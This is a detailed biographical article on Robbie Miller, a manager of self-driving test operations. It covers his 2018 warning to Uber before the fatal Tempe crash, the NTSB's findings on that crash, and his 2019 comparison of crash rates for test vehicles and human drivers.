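# Robbie Miller: a career in self-driving vehicles at Google, Uber and Pronto

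## From Google's self-driving cars to Otto and Uber

Robbie Miller is a manager who has worked on testing self-driving vehicles at Google, at the truck startup Otto and at Uber, which bought Otto in 2016. In March 2018 Miller, who knew first-hand how test fleets ran from day to day, emailed Uber's executives to warn that their test cars were unsafe. Five days later one of those cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. He went on to Pronto, a California company that makes driver-assistance equipment for trucks. By the end of August 2019 he was its chief executive and chief safety officer, according to CCJ's *New Pronto CEO advanced safety tech still on target*.

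### How a test program works

Day to day, testing a self-driving car is mostly shift work. One of the most detailed public descriptions comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, which examined Uber's Tempe site after the crash. In March 2018, according to its *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, the site had 40 test vehicles, 254 drivers, 16 supervisors called flight managers, and one site manager. The drivers worked in ten teams, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest finishing at 3:30 the next morning. Most testing took place on one 11.2-mile route through downtown Tempe, which the cars had driven thousands of times.

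Each shift included a briefing on the latest tests and software changes. The drivers then took the cars out, marked errors and near misses on a tablet, and filled in reports for the engineers. The shift ended with a ten- or fifteen-minute debrief with a supervisor. Until November 2017 the cars also picked up paying Uber customers.

A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when the software makes a mistake. (Uber and the NTSB use the term "vehicle operator".) Uber trained its safety drivers to hover over the steering wheel and the brake pedal the whole time. When Uber began its Pittsburgh trial in 2016, each car also had a co-pilot who monitored the car and its route on a laptop, as BuzzFeed's *Backseat Driving With the Head of Uber's Autonomous Car Team* describes. In Tempe the co-pilot called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations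 base. In the autumn of 2017, Uber decided to phase out the co-pilot, leaving only the safety driver in the car.

A disengagement is when control passes from the software to the safety driver. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two ways this could happen on Uber's cars. The driver could end self-driving mode at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the centre console. The system could also hand over control itself, alerting the driver with a sound. Sometimes it did so without advance warning, because a sensor had failed or the car had stopped recording data properly. The driver did get a warning before the car left the area Uber had mapped.

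Companies and regulators have used disengagements as a yardstick. California makes every company with a testing permit report them each year, and Waymo (2019), the company that grew out of Google's program, reported one per 11,017 self-driven miles for 2018. Uber also tracked how long its cars could go before a human stepped in. But the driver decides when to step in, so the count can fall because the software has improved or because drivers have become slower to intervene. Miller raised this objection in 2019, as The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) recounts.

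Miller's career spans two kinds of automation. A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must supervise it at all times. Pronto's first product for trucks was a Level 2 system. The company told De Vynck (2018), for *Key Engineer in Uber, Google Self-Driving Suit Part of New Trucking Startup*, that it worked only when the driver was engaged and watching the road. A Level 4 system drives without supervision, but only in set places and conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which by June 2026 were carrying paying passengers in ten US metropolitan areas, are an example.

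Test cars fall between Level 2 and Level 4. Uber designed its system to drive itself fully on mapped routes, as a Level 4 system does, but while the software was unfinished, a person had to watch it as closely as any Level 2 system. The safety driver was the main protection in an emergency, according to the NTSB's automation report. The safety of testing therefore depends heavily on how companies hire, train and supervise these drivers, and Miller worked on this side of the business.

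### Google and Otto

Miller "managed test operations of Google's self-driving cars", according to FleetOwner's *Pronto elevates Miller to CEO after Levandowski indictment* (2019), which gives the fullest description of his job there. The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* adds that he worked for Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who later co-founded Otto. Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* also mentions his time on Google's cars. The BBC and Cycling Weekly loosely call his employer Waymo, as Miller did in his own email, but Google's program took that name only in December 2016, when Uber already owned Otto.

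His dates are harder to establish. When Pronto made him chief executive in 2019, its announcement credited him with more than a decade in leadership positions at Google, Otto and Uber, Truckinginfo reported. This cannot be exactly right, because Google's self-driving project started in January 2009, just over nine years before Miller left Uber in March 2018. Miller himself claimed less in the same announcement, referring to "the past decade working in the AV industry" (AV means autonomous vehicle). Counting back from 2019, that would put him at Google near the beginning of the project, which is possible, but a round number in a press release is weak evidence. The published accounts do not say when he took charge of test operations, how many drivers he managed or what rules he set for them.

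Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Uber’s Self-Driving Car Plans Involve a Trucking Startup* that Levandowski and three other former Google employees founded Otto in January 2016 to build a kit that would let existing trucks drive themselves on highways, and that Uber agreed to buy the company that August. The order of Miller's employers suggests that he joined Otto before the sale, which would place his move within those seven or eight months. FleetOwner credits him with "leadership positions" at Otto and Uber but names neither post.

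Transport Topics' *Otto’s Autonomous Trucks Drive Almost 24/7 to Refine Technology of Tomorrow* describes how Otto tested its trucks at the time, but does not mention Miller. In August 2016 the company was running five converted Volvo cabs almost around the clock on highways in the San Francisco Bay Area and elsewhere. A driver with a commercial licence sat at the wheel, as the law required, with hands hovering over it, while a colleague in the next seat followed the truck's sensor data on a laptop. On city streets the driver kept control.

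Otto's founders chose highways because they were simpler. Lior Ron, one of the four, pointed out that highways have no pedestrians, crosswalks or traffic lights. So any experience Miller had of Otto's road tests before he came to Uber was with trucks that had two people in every cab, including a driver with a professional licence, and that faced few of the hazards of a downtown street.

Otto's reported price was $680 million. Levandowski writes on his website that all 90 employees went to Uber with the company, while Transport Topics put the team at more than 100. The BBC connects Miller's time at Otto with the company's sale to Uber, and none of the other accounts suggests that he joined Uber another way.

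### His post at Uber

Journalists have described Miller as holding at least four different jobs at Uber. The Information, the technology news site that published his email in December 2018, called him "a manager in the testing-operations group". The next day in *Fortune*, Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, similarly described him as an operations manager for the self-driving unit's testing. The BBC called him operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks. Two days after Corbett's article, *Fortune* published Sherman's *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (2018), which called him head of the company's self-driving truck operations. The following summer, Streetsblog USA's *BRAKE TIME* (2019) called him a "former Uber executive".

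The Information's label deserves the most trust because its reporter had the email and, as Corbett notes, the site checked the claims with current and former Uber employees. The other news stories that week followed its report, so their agreement or disagreement counts for less than independent reporting would. However, "operations manager" appears again in a passage from the trade paper *Automotive News*, which had interviewed Miller. The Truth About Cars reprinted the passage in August 2019.

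"Executive" is the label with the least support. The Information says the email went to Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit; Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software; and five other executives and lawyers. In that account, Miller is a manager writing to people above him. "Head" of truck operations is also doubtful, since Sherman is the only source for it.

The BBC's description fits what else is known about Miller, because he had come from a truck company and Uber's self-driving unit tested trucks as well as cars. It is also consistent with The Information's description, since someone in a testing-operations group could manage truck tests. Miller is most safely described as an operations manager in the testing-operations group, probably working on trucks. If so, colleagues were largely responsible for the cars he warned about, and he was judging them as someone who did similar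 work on trucks.

His duties in the post are almost as unclear as his duties at Google. The news accounts do not give the size of his team or name the sites he covered or the person he reported to.

### The organisation he joined

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh in 2015 to develop and test self-driving vehicles. Company officials told the NTSB that the group began with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 by the time of the crash. Miller therefore joined while it was growing very fast. The rules described below are those the investigators found in 2018, and some may have been introduced after he arrived.

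ATG did core development in Pittsburgh and San Francisco, research in Toronto, vehicle work in Detroit, and testing in Tempe. The NTSB also writes that ATG was testing at four of its five locations, but doesn't name the four. ATG worked on passenger cars and Class 8 trucks, the heaviest US category, which starts at about 33,000 pounds.

Uber set low minimum standards for its safety drivers. Applicants aged 21 or 22 needed three years' driving experience, and those aged 23 needed one. In the past three years they could have up to three minor traffic infractions but no major violation, and in the past seven they could have no serious violation, such as drunk driving. They also had to pass a criminal background check, an interview and a written test of driving knowledge. Neither Uber's minimums nor the law required professional driving experience. The test cars weighed too little to count as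 commercial vehicles, so their drivers needed only an ordinary licence, unlike the driver of Otto's truck.

New drivers then had three weeks of training. They normally spent the first week in Pittsburgh, where they learned company policy and practised in a test vehicle under an instructor, with a test after each block. For the other two weeks, they rode with an experienced driver in their home city, who coached them on real trips, including some with Uber passengers. The course covered cyclists, jaywalkers, animals and aggressive motorists, and ended with a final exam.

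Three weeks may be enough to learn the controls, but staying alert for hours while the car drives is harder, and few rules addressed this. Drivers could be at the wheel for up to ten hours after eight hours off duty, and had to take a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours of continuous driving. ATG had no fatigue policy, though in February 2018 it had sent its flight managers a memo reminding them that drivers who felt too tired to work could go home without punishment.

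For misconduct, ATG sorted infractions into three levels:

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "negligence" | Avoidable errors such as hitting a curb | Remedial training |
| 2, "serious" | Speeding, running a red light | Possible remedial training; further infractions within 90 days could lead to dismissal |
| 3, "critical" | Drugs or alcohol, handling a phone while driving, reckless driving that led to an accident or near miss | Dismissal |

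On paper the scheme is reasonable, and strict about phones. But its middle level left managers a lot of discretion, because a driver who ran a red light might get more training and a second offence only "could" end in dismissal. One of the points Miller would raise in his email was whether managers used that discretion well.

The truck program is less well documented. A footnote in the NTSB's automation report says that ATG had also tested on highways, which were off limits to the self-driving system in Tempe. Those tests used Volvo XC90 passenger cars running software configured for the dynamics of a truck. The footnote doesn't give a place or date or name a manager, so it doesn't show whether Miller was involved in them.

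ATG had a technical team for system safety, but it had no separate safety division or safety manager for the fleet's daily operation, so an operations manager who thought the fleet was dangerous had no operational safety office to report it to. It also had no formal plan or standard operating procedure for operational safety. The NTSB found that Uber's general company values were used in place of these, among them "We do the right thing. Period."

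## The March 2018 email and his departure from Uber

Miller had no operational safety office to turn to, so on Tuesday 13 March 2018 he wrote to the top of the division, sending an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, Jon Thomason and five other executives and lawyers. He left Uber three days later, according to The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, which relied on the *Daily Mail*. On the night of Sunday 18 March, one of ATG's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The email stayed private until The Information published it on Monday 10 December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

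Gizmodo reports that Miller was leaving for another job. He left so soon after writing the email that he had probably already arranged the move, and there is no mention in the news accounts of Uber pushing him out or of him resigning in protest. SiliconANGLE also gives the month he left, but the exact day is less certain. A departing manager risks little by being blunt, which may have affected his tone. But he was writing privately to people who could check his figures against the company's records.

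### What he alleged

"The cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage," Miller wrote. He said the usual cause was "poor behavior of the operator or the AV technology", but the published quotations don't show what share of accidents he attributed to each. Some coverage left out the technology. For example, The Verge Today (2018), an unofficial copy of The Verge's report, says he blamed the drivers for most accidents.

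Miller wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that Uber's cars "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". He also reported that safety drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary, and that near misses happened as often as every 100 miles, according to The Verge Today.

He wrote that several of the drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained" and that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal. ATG's discipline rules allowed managers to keep drivers after repeated infractions.

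Miller also described a car driving along a sidewalk for several metres, which colleagues "essentially ignored" until he spoke up, according to Gizmodo. Packt describes a near-crash in November 2017 that Miller wrote up and urged the team to investigate. He was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". These may be the same event, but Packt does not mention a sidewalk and Gizmodo gives no date. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline reposted, lists three incidents and says that logs could go unreviewed for days or weeks.

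Miller compared the response to the sidewalk incident with what he would have expected at Waymo, his old employer. He wrote that if a Waymo car had done the same, he would not have been surprised to see all of the company's vehicles "immediately grounded for weeks or longer", as quoted by road.cc. He was describing what he expected rather than a case he had seen, but he had managed test operations there and was in a good position to judge.

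Miller also compared Uber's car and truck programs. Packt reports that he belonged to the self-driving truck project, which supports the BBC's description of his job, and that he considered its safety procedures relatively good and those for the cars extremely inadequate. He was praising his own side of the business, but the comparison means that his complaint was about how Uber ran its car tests, and not simply about how Uber differed from Google.

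### Checking the numbers

February 2018 had 28 days, so damage every other day means about 14 damaged cars. At one collision per 15,000 miles, 14 collisions imply 210,000 miles of driving that month.

Two publicly reported figures from before the crash suggest a higher mileage. Meyhofer said in an interview that Uber's 215 test vehicles covered 80,000 miles a week, Canadian Underwriter reported, which comes to 320,000 in 28 days. The chipmaker Nvidia said in an announcement, carried in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles*, that the latest million self-driven miles took 100 days, a rate of 280,000 in 28 days. These totals are a third to a half higher than 210,000.

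That is fairly close for rough figures. "Nearly every other day" is not an exact count, and Miller may have left out the trucks or calculated the 15,000 miles over a longer period. The fleet may also have driven less in February than in other months. His two numbers are consistent with each other and with a fleet of Uber's size, which makes it more likely that he took them from real records but doesn't prove that either is correct.

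The NTSB's final report on Herzberg's death, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving ATG's vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. That is about two a month, far fewer than Miller's 14.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
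| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit something | 2 |
| A pedestrian vandalised the stopped test car | 2 |

In one of the two cases where the test car hit something, it struck a bent bollard in a bicycle lane. In the other, the safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

The fleet's mileage doesn't explain the difference between Miller's incident rate and the NTSB's count. Uber's fleet took about a year from September 2016 to drive its first million self-driven miles, according to Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles*. If the second million took the next 100 days and the fleet then kept up that pace, it had driven roughly 2.85 million miles by the crash. Over that distance, the NTSB's 37 incidents come to one per 77,000 miles, while Miller's rate would have meant about 190 incidents.

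Most likely, Miller and the NTSB were counting different things. The NTSB counted only vehicles in autonomous mode, but safety drivers also drove the cars themselves. The NTSB's operations report shows that the driver in the Tempe crash had logged 234 hours in test cars, only 152 of them in autonomous mode. If she was typical, safety drivers were driving manually about a third of the time, and any damage they caused then would be in Miller's count but not in the NTSB's.

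Miller also seems to have counted any damage, which could include a wheel scraped on a curb. Curb strikes were common enough for ATG to use them as its example of a minor infraction, but none are among the NTSB's 37. The NTSB took its list from ATG's records, and if Miller was right that staff were slow to examine incidents, some may never have reached those records. February may also have been a bad month.

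Nobody outside Uber can say how much each of these matters without the company's damage log. But the figure of one collision per 15,000 miles is best read as a rate for the whole operation, including human driving, rather than as a crash rate for the software.

Miller's figure for takeovers also calls for caution. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn’t Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes a *New York Times* report that, as of March 2018, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. A year earlier, drivers had intervened about every 0.67 miles on one Arizona route and every 1.3 miles on another, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

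Miller's figure of one to three miles is plausible alongside these if he counted every takeover. ATG's drivers marked takeovers on the tablet as "Critical" if the situation was potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it was harmless. Leaving out some of the harmless takeovers would give a longer distance between takeovers.

Waymo (2018) reported 0.18 disengagements per 1,000 miles in California for 2017, or one per 5,600 miles. It isn't fair to compare this with Miller's figure, which would make Uber look thousands of times worse. BuzzFeed News points out that Google had told regulators its published counts left out many thousands of routine disengagements a year. Uber was still well behind. Morris (2017) had concluded this from leaked company documents in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, a year before the email.

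### What he proposed and how Uber responded

Miller asked Uber to put a second person back in every car, as Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports. According to the BBC's report, he also proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, stopping testing after every accident, and reviewing incidents immediately. He wanted the division to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", a line Corbett quoted in Fortune.

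The proposed 85% cut would have left about 32 of the 215 test vehicles on the road. Restoring the second person in each car would have reversed a change that ATG had made only months earlier. In September and October 2017, it had merged the two jobs into one after a new tablet made it easier to record events. ATG told the NTSB that using one person per car also let it run more cars.

There was also pressure to move faster. The *New York Times*, quoted in Mother Jones, reported that Uber aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018. Managers in the Phoenix area also wanted to give the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride without glitches during a visit planned for April.

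None of the people Miller addressed replied, according to The Information's sources, though his superior told him the team would look into the matter. Five days is too short for a proper review, and the lack of a reply in that time doesn't show that the executives had rejected his warning. But they could have paused testing while they looked into it, as Uber did immediately after the crash, when it grounded its whole fleet.

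When the email became public, Uber neither confirmed nor disputed its contents. It said that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road" and would resume testing only after making key safety improvements and getting Pennsylvania's permission. The Information checked Miller's claims with 15 former and five current Uber employees. Their accounts substantially support his general picture, although the news reports do not show which of his figures they could confirm. Business Insider separately found insiders who described "rampant infighting" at ATG and believed that its cars should not have been on the open road at night.

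Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, ten days after the email became public. It now ran the cars on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each. Any ATG employee could report a concern and request that testing stop. Much of this resembles what Miller had asked for, and one of The Information's sources said that the company's review after the crash had covered the issues in his email. But Uber had also commissioned an outside review, and a death on the road was reason enough to make such changes, so it is impossible to tell how much they owed to Miller.

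### The crash in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was crossing Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors picked her up in time, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
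| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown object; the software assumes it is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her |
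| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle again, now in the car's path, and recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might cross.

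ATG deliberately built in the one-second delay between recognising the emergency and sounding the alert, because it worried that false alarms would make the cars brake violently. During that second, the software held off braking while it rechecked the danger or the safety driver took over. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

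The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and weak safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

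### The email against the NTSB's findings

Miller's point about the second person was his most accurate. The NTSB concluded that removing the co-pilot had given the remaining driver more to do and taken away a safeguard. A co-pilot busy with a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, but the driver seems very unlikely to have streamed a show for the whole trip with a colleague beside her. The *New York Times* reported that other employees had raised concerns when Uber moved to single drivers.

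He was also right about the culture. ATG had no formal safety plan, and it had given the duties of safety manager to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

The evidence on the drivers is mixed. ATG's policy required drug tests before employment, but it had tested nobody who started after May 2017, which supports Miller's complaint about vetting. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules. This is probably an undercount, because supervisors seldom checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem. ATG dismissed nine of the drivers and retrained the other nine, although the rules called for dismissal. Half is more than the "rarely" in Miller's email, but he was writing about dismissals for poor driving, for which the NTSB gives no figures.

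Better vetting and stricter discipline would probably not have kept this driver off the road, though. She had completed her training, had never been disciplined, and had received a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her licence, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It pointed instead to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. The driver had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Miller wrote mainly about bad drivers, but the NTSB's finding implies that a company must expect ordinary drivers to lapse and plan for it.

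The news accounts of the email don't mention the repeated reclassification, the one-second delay, or that ATG had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever ATG's software was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. Miller warned only in general terms that the technology was causing accidents. An operations manager would see what the cars did on the road but might well not know how the code handled a pedestrian.

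Neither Miller's name nor his emailed warning appears in the NTSB's final report, which the board adopted eleven months after The Information's article, or in the earlier operations report and its list of attachments. The agency therefore neither confirmed nor rejected his figures. Its findings may still not be entirely independent of his warning, because its investigators drew on Uber's internal review, which reportedly covered the points he had raised.

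## His 2019 study of crash rates in self-driving tests

In April 2019, thirteen months after his email to Uber's executives, Miller made a similar complaint in public about the whole industry. He was then chief safety officer of Pronto, and he published *Closing the Curtains on Safety Theater* on Medium. The Truth About Cars quotes him as defining "safety theater" as "creating the illusion of safety instead of actually delivering on safety". His main evidence was that self-driving test cars had a higher crash rate than ordinary motorists, even with a safety driver on board.

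### The measures he rejected

Companies liked to advertise how many miles their cars had driven. Miller called total miles a "leading indicator" of the risk that a program would hurt people or damage property, according to Mind Matters' *Are self-driving cars really safer?* (2019). If a fleet crashes at a steady rate, driving more miles leads to more crashes, and total miles don't show whether the software is getting better.

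Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND, whom Mind Matters quotes, calculated that proving self-driving cars safe in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. This weakens the argument a company might make that it needs its test miles to prove its cars safe. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives a rate of about 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2018. Even a fleet that killed nobody would have to drive about 265 million miles before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. All the companies testing in California had driven fewer than 3.7 million autonomous miles between them by November 2018. Miller's study relied on the fact that ordinary crashes are common enough to measure over a few million miles.

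He also rejected miles per disengagement, partly because it rewards safety drivers for not intervening. If a car meets ten doubtful situations in 10,000 miles, a cautious driver takes over in all ten, and the company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement. A driver who waits to see whether the car can handle each situation might take over only twice, and the company would report 5,000. The software is the same in both cases, but the second driver gets the better figure by risking other people's safety eight times.

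Miller also complained that companies used "their own absurd definitions of what a disengagement is" and so erased thousands of safety-related ones. California's figures are at least consistent with companies counting in very different ways. Goodall cites 159,840 takeovers between September 2014 and November 2018, or one every 23 miles. Waymo drove most of the state's autonomous miles and reported one disengagement per several thousand miles in 2017 and 2018, so other companies must account for nearly all the takeovers. Waymo's technology was ahead of theirs, but the published counts can't show how much of the gap comes from better software rather than a narrower definition.

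### The comparison

Miller proposed looking at crashes instead. Since September 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report every crash, however minor, and to report each year how many miles their cars drove in autonomous mode, as Goodall (2021) explains in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*. Miller set these reports against the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), which put cameras and motion sensors in the private cars of more than 3,500 American drivers from 2012 to 2014. Researchers call this a naturalistic study, because it records people's everyday driving. Streetsblog USA gives his results:

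| Crashes per million miles | Test vehicles | Human drivers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Property damage | 22.9 | 17.7 | 1.3 |

SHRP 2 was a sensible source of data on human crashes. Most statistics on these crashes come from police reports, and people often don't call the police about a scraped bumper. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report even that kind of damage. SHRP 2's sensors also picked up minor bumps, so Miller avoided the worst mismatch between the human and self-driving data.

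His categories still don't quite match. The two human rates add up to 20.2, the same total that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) had calculated from SHRP 2 after adjusting for drivers' ages, so he probably took them from its work. VTTI sorted crashes by severity, and its most serious category, Level 1, seems to be the source of Miller's 2.5. In *Safety on City Streets*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues put 120 of 932 SHRP 2 crashes (13%) in Level 1, and 2.5 is 12% of 20.2.

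Level 1 and "injury" cover different sets of crashes. According to VTTI's *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data* (2016), Level 1 includes crashes with an airbag deployment, a rollover or a tow, even if nobody was hurt, but an injury counts only if it would require a doctor's visit. California's reports include milder complaints. Pokorny and Høye summarise a count of 115 California collisions up to June 2019, of which 14% caused an injury, usually minor, and 92% happened at very low speed. If Miller counted every reported injury, a crash that caused only a stiff neck would go in the injury row for a test car but might not for a human driver.

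The news accounts don't give the number of crashes behind his rates, but it can be roughly estimated. If he used all of California's data up to November 2018, his rates imply about 16 crashes with injuries and 84 with property damage. The count of 115 collisions also implies about 16 with injuries. If crashes occur independently and at random, these numbers are consistent with true rates of 2.5 to 7.1 injury crashes and 18.3 to 28.3 property-damage crashes per million miles. The bottom of each range is close to the human rate, which has its own margin of error. The evidence therefore leans toward Miller's conclusion, but the gap is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If he used a shorter period, the ranges would be wider.

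### Why earlier studies disagreed

Researchers had been comparing the crash rates of self-driving test cars and conventional vehicles since 2015, with conflicting results. In *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, Schoettle and Sivak (2015) found that test cars crashed 9.1 times per million miles, against 4.1 for conventional vehicles. The test-car figure came from only 11 crashes, all involving Google's cars, and the confidence intervals overlapped slightly, so they could not rule out that the test cars were safer. They had already raised the conventional figure from 1.9 to allow for unreported crashes, but Goodall points out that it still left out bumps too small to report to the police, which the test-car figure included.

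Three months later VTTI published a study that Google had commissioned. Its researchers almost certainly used the same 11 crashes but reached the opposite conclusion, mainly because they chose a different baseline for human drivers. Google's cars again had the lower rate for more serious crashes, but that rate was based on only four crashes.

| Study | Crashes counted | Test cars, per million miles (95% interval) | Humans, per million miles (95% interval) |
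|---|---|---|---|
| Schoettle and Sivak | All for test cars, police-reportable for humans | 9.1 (4.5–16.3) | 4.1 (3.5–4.7) |
| VTTI | All | 8.8 (2.6–22.8) | 20.2 (17.7–23.0) |
| VTTI | Police-reportable | 3.2 (0.4–11.4) | 4.2 (2.8–9.9) |
| Miller, both rows added | All | 27.2 | 20.2 |

Miller's human total is the same as VTTI's, so the difference between their conclusions comes from the test cars. VTTI studied only Google's, which drove mostly around suburban Mountain View. By 2018 California's data also covered Cruise, a General Motors company that tested mainly in downtown San Francisco. Goodall found that other vehicles ran into the back of Cruise's cars 43.6 times per million miles, compared with 10.4 for Waymo's. In *Capturing the Real Safety Potential of Automation*, a talk he gave as Pronto's chief operating officer, Stojanovski (2019) attributed 66 of that year's 70 crashes in autonomous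 mode to two companies. Miller's rate for "the industry" is therefore a poor guide to a typical company's rate, and it could change just because one large fleet drove a bigger share of the miles.

Miller said on the *Automotive News* podcast *Shift* in August 2019 that test cars were crashing more often than a normal driver would "driving in the same domain", according to Streetsblog USA. His figures don't support a same-domain comparison, because the SHRP 2 total covers all kinds of road, including quiet residential streets and interstates, while most of the test cars' crashes happened in busy commercial areas. Goodall found that human drivers in SHRP 2 were about twice as likely per mile to be rear-ended in business districts as on roads in general. Miller's overall gap would disappear if the human crash rate on the test cars' streets were just 35% above the average.

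### Rear-end crashes and blame

Collisions from behind seem to account for the entire gap. Goodall put them at 17.2 per million miles for test cars in California up to March 2020, and 3.6 for human drivers. Subtracting these from Miller's totals leaves about 10 other crashes per million miles for the test cars and 16.6 for humans. The comparison is only approximate, because the periods differ and the human total includes many minor incidents in which a car left the road, which may be rare in city testing. Still, these numbers make it hard to conclude that test cars were worse at everything.

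The usual defence was that the driver behind was to blame. Miller accepted that self-driving cars did a "good job at avoiding collisions where they would be found at-fault", but thought they were "significantly worse at avoiding crashes that should be preventable". On this view, a crash counts against a driver who could reasonably have avoided it, even if the law blames somebody else. Stojanovski asked how people would judge a motorist who kept crashing but was "never legally at fault". Miller blamed the preventable crashes on immature software and safety drivers who stepped in too late.

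Some evidence supports Miller. In Goodall's data, other vehicles hit stationary test cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for human drivers in business districts. For moving cars the rates were 8.4 and 6.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Goodall concluded that any fault in the cars' behaviour probably lay in when and where they stopped, not in how hard they braked. Other observers had noticed that the cars came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on red.

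So the test cars may well have been surprising the people behind them. But the law requires a full stop at a stop sign, and it would be odd to ask a safety driver to prevent a crash by rolling through. Total crash rates also can't show that test cars were worse than human drivers at avoiding preventable crashes. That would require judging each crash by the same standard for both, and the accounts of Miller's study don't mention any such assessment.

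### What he proposed

Miller wanted companies to test far less on public roads, focus on avoiding preventable crashes and let outsiders audit their programs, according to Streetsblog USA. On the podcast he complained that the conversation was "based on trust", with every company asking the public to take its word. He also criticized the voluntary safety reports that companies sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, as "glossy safety brochures with little substance".

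He also wanted companies to be ready to ground a whole fleet when something went wrong, as he had urged Uber to do after accidents. He admitted it was hard to call in hundreds of vehicles and leave hundreds of safety drivers idle, possibly for weeks, but said "you need to be able to make that sort of decision."

Outside audits look like the strongest of these ideas. An auditor with access to a company's video and mileage could resolve much of the uncertainty in Miller's study, including which crashes were preventable. Driving fewer miles on public roads would immediately reduce crashes, but it would also make a company's crash rate harder to measure. All the testing in California had barely produced enough data for Miller's comparison.

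His proposals also suited his employer. Pronto was selling a driver-assistance system for trucks, so criticism of companies that were trying to remove the driver helped its case. The Truth About Cars wondered how much of the study was a sales pitch. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that a Pronto press release that August used the phrase "closing the curtain on safety theater" to help promote the product. Even more awkwardly, Stojanovski boasted in his talk of a coast-to-coast trip with "zero disengagements", then a few slides later dismissed miles per disengagement as a dangerously poor way to gauge progress.

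None of this makes Miller's crash rates wrong. California's reports are public, and other researchers have used both of his data sources. Google also had an interest in the VTTI study. But a baseline that ignored road type made the companies testing driverless cars look worse, and Pronto stood to gain from that.

### Evidence since 2019

Miller told *Automotive News* that other programs were "basically spouting science fiction about things that are years away". Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix the next year.

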